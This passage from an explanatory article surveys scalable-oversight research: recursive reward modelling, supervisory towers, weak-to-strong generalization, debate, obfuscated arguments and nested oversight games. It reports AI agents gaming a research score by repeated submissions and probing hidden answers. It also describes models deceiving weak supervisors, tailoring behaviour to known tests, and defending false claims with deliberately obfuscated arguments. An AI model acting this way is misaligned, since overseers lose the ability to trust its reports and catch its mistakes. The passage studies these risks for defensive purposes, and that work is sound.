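Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related method, *recursive reward modelling*, in 2018. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge examples of a system's work, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to score well with that model. This stops working when people can't judge the work. The recursive version uses reward modelling to train helpers that make the work easier for people to judge.

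One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and judging a whole novel for every training step would take far too long. People could instead train one helper to summarise the plot, another to check the grammar, and a third to describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and people can judge the results more easily. They could use the helpers' reports to judge the novels. If a helper's work was too hard to judge, people could train more helpers to assist with judging it.

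The three methods make different assumptions about where people start:

| Method | What people must be able to do at the first step | What must hold at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's chain | Understand and verify an AI slightly more intelligent than they are | Each AI can do the same for the next one |
| Iterated amplification | Check an assistant that is weaker than they are | People can split up hard questions, and each new assistant learns the team's answers without acquiring other aims |
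| Recursive reward modelling | Judge the work of the simplest helpers unaided | Judging work with help remains easier than doing it |

Amplification and recursive reward modelling have an easier first step than Armstrong's chain, because people begin with work they can already judge. But people who judge a novel by a helper's plot summary still rely on the helper. If it has learned to write summaries that people like, training will reward the AI novelist for whatever the summaries make look good.

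### The regress of supervisors

An old objection applies to all of these methods. If a supervisor needs checking, so does whoever checks the supervisor, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to turn this objection into a mathematical proof.

The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953. If a program could always tell whether another program was safe, we could use it to tell whether any program Q will finish. We would write a new program that runs Q in isolation and does something forbidden if Q finishes, so the new program would be unsafe exactly when Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another will finish, so no such safety checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except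 those that all programs have or none has. Mathematicians call questions that no program can always answer correctly *undecidable*.

Gumbau Mezquita defines a *supervisory tower* as a sequence of systems *M*<sub>0</sub>, *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> and so on. *M*<sub>0</sub> is the AGI that people want to control, and each later system has to verify a safety property of the one before it. The theorem assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself under a rule that would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. No algorithm can then decide in general whether a supervisor will still be reliable after its next rewrite. Adding another supervisor doesn't solve this, because the same result applies to it and nothing checks the last system in the tower. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no finite tower can guarantee that *M*<sub>0</sub> will stay safe.

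Supervisors in this tower must be at least as powerful as the systems they check, which is the reverse of Armstrong's chain. Gumbau Mezquita rejects weaker supervisors because they can examine only a limited set of cases, and a system could behave perfectly in those cases and badly in all the others.

### What undecidability leaves open

The proof shows that no method can verify all possible supervisors, but it doesn't follow that a particular one can't be verified. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes, yet anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will finish. Similarly, it may be possible to prove that one carefully designed supervisor will remain reliable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can determine whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long.

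Developers can also choose a design that avoids the theorem's assumptions. They could forbid supervisors to rewrite themselves, or allow a change only if it comes with a formal proof that the supervisor will still work. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always reaches a verdict, but it allows one that is always right and sometimes gives no verdict. Developers could reject any change that gets no verdict, though they would lose some safe improvements. Gumbau Mezquita fairly regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but a supervisor needs to be good at checking and may not need the freedom to rewrite itself.

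A weak checker can sometimes cover every case, rather than a sample, by checking a proof. HOL Light's small kernel confirmed a theorem about infinitely many packings of balls this way, but the method works only for a property that somebody has stated formally.

The theorem also concerns guarantees, whereas people accept most safety measures because they work with high probability. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that evades a weak supervisor by assuming that the choice of test cases is fixed in advance and that the system's behaviour can depend on it. If people choose the tests at random and keep them secret, the system can't tailor its behaviour to them, and 300 tests will probably expose a system that misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases. Rare misbehaviour remains a serious problem, because 300 random tests have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of catching a system that misbehaves in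 one case in a million.

Mathematical methods called probabilistic proofs let a weak party test a strong one much more efficiently. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson suggests using them for successive generations of AGI with very different abilities. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person wants to know whether two balls have different colours. The person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again, and asks someone with normal colour vision whether the balls were swapped. If the colours are the same, the second person can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

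The colour-blind person never learns to see the difference but can still become almost certain that it exists. The method requires a precise claim and questions that only someone with the relevant knowledge can reliably answer. To use it on an AGI, developers would need such questions about safety, but nobody has yet defined safety precisely enough to write them.

Armstrong had told the SL4 list that his procedure was imperfect and would depend on political decisions made along the way. He also asked for help with the part of his paper that listed the ways it could be wrong.

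## A small model's labels train a large one: weak-to-strong generalization

In Armstrong's chain, each AI has to understand the next one well enough to judge it. A weaker system could also influence a stronger one by supplying the examples it learns from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) tested this idea by having small language models label data and then training much larger models on those labels. The large models usually made fewer mistakes than the small ones, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalization*. The small models stood in for people, who may one day have to train systems more capable than they are.

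### Measuring the recovered gap

Each experiment compared three scores.

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and measured its score. They then had it answer new questions. These answers, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
2. They trained a large model on the weak labels and measured its score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score served as the ceiling.

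All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had already been trained to continue text. This training took about 10 million times as much computing for the largest model as for the smallest.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the large model covers when it learns from weak labels:

(score with weak labels − small model's score) / (ceiling − small model's score)

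Suppose the small model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the ceiling is 90 per cent. If the large model scores 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50 per cent of the gap. A model that copied the small one exactly would recover none of it. The formula requires correct answers, so it can't measure progress on tasks too hard for people.

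### Good results on language, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests, each reduced to yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling on data from ChatGPT's training, where the model had to predict which of two replies a person preferred.

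| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of using a larger strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | Recovery rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Recovery fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Recovery stayed low |

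Reward modelling is the closest of the three to what a developer would need, because its labels record human judgements of an AI's behaviour. Burns and colleagues could not explain why its results were so much worse than those of the language tests. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably not be enough for systems that surpass people.

The poor result improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the large model on the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. Recovery rose to 30 to 40 per cent when they also stopped the training at the best moment, but they could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

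### Letting the large model disagree

Plain training rewards the large model for reproducing the weak labels, including the wrong ones. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence term*, which also rewards the model for sticking to its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, the model then trains towards the target

(1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*

Here *w* is the small model's probability of "yes", *s* is the large model's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and *α* is the weight given to that answer. Suppose the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the large model's answer is "yes", and *α* is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training pushes the large model towards "yes", although the small model's label alone would push it towards "no". The researchers raised *α* gradually from zero so that the large model learned the task from the labels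 before its own answers counted.

The confidence term raised median recovery on the language tests from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest model. It slightly reduced recovery when the strong model was smaller. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 trained this way by a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

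The rounding also relied on knowing that about half of the correct answers were "yes", which a developer may not know about a new task. The confidence term gives the supervised model's own answers more influence over its training. This helps only while those answers are better than the labels and the model has no reason to misreport them.

### Three links on chess puzzles

Chess gave Burns and colleagues a reason to try a chain. A small model could teach a slightly larger one fairly well but could teach a much larger one almost nothing, so several short steps might work better than a long one. They called this *bootstrapping*, and each chain had three links:

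1. A small model, trained on correct answers, labelled 50,000 new puzzles. The researchers trained a somewhat larger model on these labels.
2. That model labelled another 50,000 puzzles, which they used to train a third, still larger model.
3. The third model labelled a final 50,000 for the largest model.

The chain recovered substantially more of the gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels, especially for the largest models. Its accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas with a single step accuracy levelled off, and in some cases the large model ended up worse at the puzzles than it had been before any training.

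In early tests, the same procedure helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, because recovery on those tasks did not fall as the capability gap widened, so there was less to gain from narrowing it.

This was a working version of the hand-over design, in which each system plays no further part once its successor is ready. But no model in the chain inspected another. The researchers supplied correct answers only at the start, and they knew the chain had worked because they had the solutions to the test puzzles.

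### When mistakes in the labels pass on

A large model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on because it already knows a lot about the task. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate which question the model should answer, and they can do this even if many of them are wrong. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this explanation, in which the weak model is a small network specialised in one task.

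The pattern of mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a small model labels 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. If the 30 are scattered at random, the large model can't predict them, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to answer correctly. If the small model gets all the long questions wrong, the large model can easily learn to do the same.

Burns and colleagues tested this by creating labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. With random mistakes, the large model did far better than its labels. When the large model could reproduce the small one's reasoning exactly, it improved on the labels very little. Results with real small models' mistakes fell in between. Large models often learned the task first and began copying the mistakes later, but the largest models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did.

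Extra data doesn't solve the problem, because with unlimited weak labels, plain training would eventually produce a perfect copy of the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly shows mathematically that a strong model that fully achieves the training objective cannot do much better than its supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that having the strong model clean up the labels first still leaves a systematic error. It proves that a procedure without this error exists, but doesn't provide one that is practical for language models.

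The strong model may also learn something from the weak one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. The strong model gained more when the two models' answers differed more, which suggests that the weak model had information the strong one lacked. They also found that the mistakes of leading models are becoming more alike, so this gain may shrink.

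### Why people may be worse supervisors than small models

One of Burns and colleagues' two main reservations about applying their results to people was that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing. Such a model could satisfy a human supervisor by giving the answer a person would give, including the person's mistakes. The models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small language models.

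To see how much this matters, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the small model's answer to every question. Recovery on the language tests dropped from about 20 per cent to almost zero, or from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the confidence term.

They also cautioned that the large models had probably seen similar tasks before. The models' training text contained many human discussions of science and ethics, but no text shows how to do a task that no person can do. Knowledge that a model has worked out for itself may be harder to draw out. A small experiment with images was more encouraging. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled pictures for a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time and the newer network reached 64.2 per cent, recovering about 42 per cent of the gap between AlexNet and the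 ceiling of 74.9 per cent.

Instead of using weak labels, people might train a model on correct answers to easy questions and hope it does well on hard ones. Armstrong had doubted that practice on small problems would be enough. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles helped models with moderately harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than before, or slightly worse. On the language tests, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

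### Choosing which labels to trust

EleutherAI, a research group, soon found the same effect in openly available models. It used labels from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to train a Llama model with 8 billion, and observed the effect on 21 language datasets. Most of its attempts to improve the method failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of a consistent benefit.

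Burns and colleagues tried training the large model on only the labels the small model was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success using the small model's internal activity to choose labels. They trained a small network to predict from this activity whether the small model's answer was correct, using one test with known answers. They then used the network to rate the small model's labels on other tests, and trained the large model on the highest-rated ones.

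Their average scores on five multiple-choice tests show how much the choice of labels can matter:

| | Qwen3 (0.6B teaching 14B) | OLMo2 (1B teaching 13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Large model before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

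The large Qwen model was already far ahead of its supervisor before training. By Burns and colleagues' measure, it had recovered 78 per cent of the gap without seeing any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore count only improvement over the untrained large model. By this stricter measure, the OLMo2 model gained 12 per cent of the possible benefit from randomly chosen labels and 96 per cent from trusted labels. Filtering the labels mattered much less on competition mathematics, where randomly chosen labels already gave most of the benefit.

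Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained model became the next supervisor. They report that the gains accumulated and that the chain did better than a single step as the models grew. This supports the earlier chess result and extends it to a method that filters the labels at each link.

But the filter became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also depends on reading the supervisor's internal activity, which isn't possible in the same way with a human supervisor.

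*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) argues that just filtering out wrong labels can leave the strong model with poorer questions to learn from, so that it does badly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and recovered up to 100 per cent of the gap in mathematics for some models.

Other methods let the strong model partly control its supervision. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it determines when it needs the weak labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), it learns from several weak models and adjusts how much weight each one gets. It usually gave the most weight to the best weak model, although that model wasn't identified in advance.

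### Nine AI agents look for a better method

The recovered gap is a single number that a program can calculate, so AI agents can try to increase it without waiting for human judgement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try this. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which chatbot replies people preferred, much like the task on which OpenAI had done badly.

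Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods, and their best result recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

One of their methods, which recovered 93 per cent, relied heavily on the strong model's consistency. It searched the model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones. The search could not show which side of the pattern meant "better", so the method used the side that agreed with most of the weak labels. It then favoured examples on which the pattern and the label agreed. Finally, it trained the strong model to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. The weak model still supplied labels for part of the training, but much of the guidance came from the strong model itself.

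The 97 per cent probably overestimates how well the best method would do elsewhere. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Some trained from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated.

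Tests on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and, in coding, 47 per cent, about twice the human result. The second method tested recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, where it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple, but the agents' success remains unconfirmed at commercial scale.

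### A supervisor that cannot check its student

A weak model that supplies training labels is not monitoring the strong model, and successful training can make the strong model harder for the weak one to judge.

In the earlier example, the small model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the large one answers 75 correctly after learning from it. Suppose both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 15, so that the small model alone is right on 10 and the large model alone on 25. If the small model acted as a monitor and flagged every answer it disagreed with, it would raise 35 flags, but only 10 would mark real mistakes. It would miss 15 of the large model's 25 mistakes, a miss rate of 60 per cent, and flag 25 of its 75 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 33 per cent.

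Training on weak labels could still help with monitoring indirectly. Burns and colleagues suggest using it to build a strong model for assessing whether code is safe to run or a statement is true. People could then use this model to check other systems, but they would have to trust that it had generalized correctly to cases they could not judge themselves.

That trust depends on Burns and colleagues' stated assumption that a model trained only to continue text has no long-term goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that strong models can deceive weak supervisors. If a model answered honestly only where its supervisors could recognise a mistake, their tests would give the same results as for an honest model.

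## Debate before a weaker judge

A small model that trains a large one on weak labels is still a poor judge of the result. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called *debate* to help such a judge. Two equally strong AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

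Debate is meant to strengthen a link in the chain of supervision by making the overseer's job easier. When a system as capable as the one that made a mistake points it out, the judge only has to recognise the mistake rather than find it.

### From a large code change to one version number

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one AI reviews a large, complicated change that another AI has made to a program.

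1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author works through the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one of these steps, which uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and says that the library doesn't behave as the author claims.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

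The judge now only has to look up the version number. If the reviewer is right, the author's defence fails. If the author is right, the judge has confirmed only one small fact about the code. But a capable reviewer who wanted to win would have raised the most serious problem it could find, so the judge can also infer that the reviewer probably found nothing more serious.

This kind of narrowing takes few rounds. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. The author states the intermediate result after step 500, and the critic says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They then divide the disputed half in the same way. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single step, and 20 are enough for a calculation with a million steps. But in each round, the critic has to know which half contains the mistake.

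### When only the debaters can read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, weakened the judges by hiding information from them. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

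For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, an arrangement called *consultancy*. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored about 93 per cent, so debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap for AI judges. The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. This is encouraging because training debaters to win would also make them more persuasive.

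The debater with the correct answer had an advantage in these experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, at least on subjective questions. If that also holds for factual questions, debate may work less well when both debaters share a false belief, because the debater defending the truth would be arguing against its own view.

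Khan and colleagues' judges lacked information but not necessarily intelligence. They could also rely on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who was assigned an answer to argue for.

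Debate compared less favourably with a judge who had no help. It helped when the judge could not see the text, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the text helped more. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse after reading a debate than when it answered alone, so a capability gap can be too wide for debate to help.

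The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because its answers were assigned at random and a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. Real advisers usually give the answer they think is correct, so Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, a judge could score 84 per cent by always agreeing with such an adviser.

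Judges believed such an adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding form of debate, where one debater defended its own choice and the other opposed it, judges did slightly worse when the choice was correct but much better when it was wrong. This can be a good trade-off for oversight, because a judge who agrees with everything has a miss rate of 100 per cent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the lone adviser a fairer chance by always letting it defend its own solution. Their debates added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed solution. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect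 solutions.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
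| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |

Where debate helped, judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that this happened when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. The study covered only five pairs, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

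Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. These judges seem to have gained more from a second opinion than from the gradual narrowing of the dispute that makes debate attractive in theory.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who expects an AI system to be right may therefore look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 192 people who knew that a chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose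 an answer, talked to the chatbot, and could then change their answer.

Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the chatbot alone scored 75 per cent. They would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, but they would then have been useless as overseers.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which is like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It did make people more accurate on questions the chatbot had got wrong, which matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

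Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a full debate could overcome false beliefs. They chose unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

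After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser who had an assigned answer, it did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. The researchers also asked some people about a related statement that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy was about 8 points higher than before the debate, but this could easily have been due to chance.

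AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that decline may have been due to chance. Combining the weighted votes of several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent for people but did not significantly improve it for AI judges. This is discouraging for a chain of overseers, where most of the judges would be AI systems.

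Nearly all of these experiments used existing models that were told to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning. Carro and colleagues cite two more recent experiments with training. Kenton and others reported in 2026 that debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and others used a weaker AI judge to train models on mathematics. The models became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

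### One flaw in a thousand steps

Even a perfect judge needs a debater who can point to the mistake. In experiments described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), people debated physics questions before human judges. The researchers found rules that dealt with several kinds of trickery, such as evasive answers and words whose meaning shifted during the debate. But they found no remedy for a strategy called the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

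One example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can divide each range again, and the honest debater still can't say which claim is false.

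Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this trick. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose plausible claims that would support the wrong answer, each with about an even chance of being true. Some of the claims were false, but not obviously.

The judge could check some steps at random. The table shows the chance of finding at least one flaw in an argument with 1,000 steps.

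| Steps checked | If 1 step is flawed | If 100 steps are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 950 | 95% | 100% |

Dividing the argument in half ten times doesn't help if the critic has to guess which half to pursue each time, because the chance of guessing correctly all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

The judge can't draw a conclusion from the critic's failure to find a flaw either. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. The judge would therefore accept false arguments by always siding with the author, or reject sound ones by always siding with the critic. Judging each step separately requires very high confidence in each one. If each step in a 1,000-step argument independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance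 that they are all correct is only about 37 per cent.

This is a more precise version of the worry that people can't follow a powerful system's long chains of inference. The judge can understand any step the debaters show it, but that isn't enough. A formal proof avoids the problem because a program checks every step, but in ordinary language, writing out every step may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

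Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that only many flaws would make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions don't have such arguments behind them. An expert may be right to trust an intuition that comes from long experience, even if they can't turn it into steps a layperson could check.

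### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw.

1. The first debater, the *prover*, divides a claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The second, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and also states how likely the different combinations are.
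3. The prover chooses one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They divide that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. How many points depends on the size of the error. In the earlier rounds, points also depend on whether the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims are consistent with its probability for the larger one.

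Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. It can still give the whole claim no chance of being true, because it also assigns a probability of 100 per cent to exactly one part being false. The prover has to choose a part and can say that 90 per cent is too low. If a person then judges that part, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing.

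If all ten parts are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 points every time. An estimator that casts doubt on a sound argument therefore loses. The scoring distinguishes this from the case where an honest estimator faces an obfuscated argument, even though the estimator says the same thing in both cases and the judge can't tell them apart.

The difference shrinks as the number of necessary parts grows. With 1,000 parts, the estimator can reject the whole claim while giving each part a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. An honest prover then gains only 0.001 points by showing that a part is true, which is too little to guide training well.

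### Which arguments are stable enough

To exclude such fragile arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*. Suppose each part of a true argument has at most a probability *ε* of turning out wrong. The argument is stable with value *ρ* if the probability that such errors change the conclusion is at most *ρε*, however the errors are related. If *ρ* is low, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

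An argument that needs all three of its parts has a *ρ* of 3. If any two of its three true parts would be enough, *ρ* is 1.5, because two parts would have to be wrong to defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing. An argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 1,000, so a 0.1 per cent doubt about each step can be enough to reject it.

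Dividing a long argument into fewer parts per round doesn't avoid this problem, because the values of *ρ* multiply across rounds. If the debaters halve the 1,000 steps each time, *ρ* is 2 in each round, but the product over ten rounds is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly in proportion to this product. With six rounds and three parts in each, any two of which are enough, the product is 1.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 11.

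An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, but an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore errs by rejecting some true claims rather than accepting false ones. These results are from the corrected version of July 2026. An earlier version's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong.

Scientific and legal conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can meet the condition. Long mathematical proofs generally can't, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program formally check the mathematical parts of an argument. Software is harder to classify, since one bad line can spoil an otherwise correct program. They suggest that the prover supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. Passing those tests could support a claim that the code usually works,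 but it would be much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden a fault that only one rare input triggers. The same weakness applies to a plan with many points where a single failure would be disastrous.

The proof also leaves practical problems. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The limit on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each round. That factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. In the last round, a person's judgement counts as the truth, though it may be unreliable if the person has already formed an opinion.

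Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the method on language models. They recommend that anyone who does so should train the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has learned to find the flaws in its latest arguments.

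## Oversight games and the arithmetic of a chain

Even if debate makes individual judges more reliable, a chain of overseers can still fail at any link. Its designers need to know how quickly oversight becomes less reliable as the capability gap widens, and whether a few links with large gaps would work better than many with small ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

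Researchers had language models play games in which one side oversees the other, and used the results to estimate the chance that oversight would succeed at every step of a chain. Their chain, which they call *nested scalable oversight*, follows the hand-over design, in which each system, once vetted, oversees the next.

### Separate ratings for Guards and Houdinis

In each game, a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini* from evading oversight. The researchers matched each model as Guard against each model as Houdini. They gave every model two *Elo ratings*, one for each role, since a model may be better at detecting deception than at practising it.

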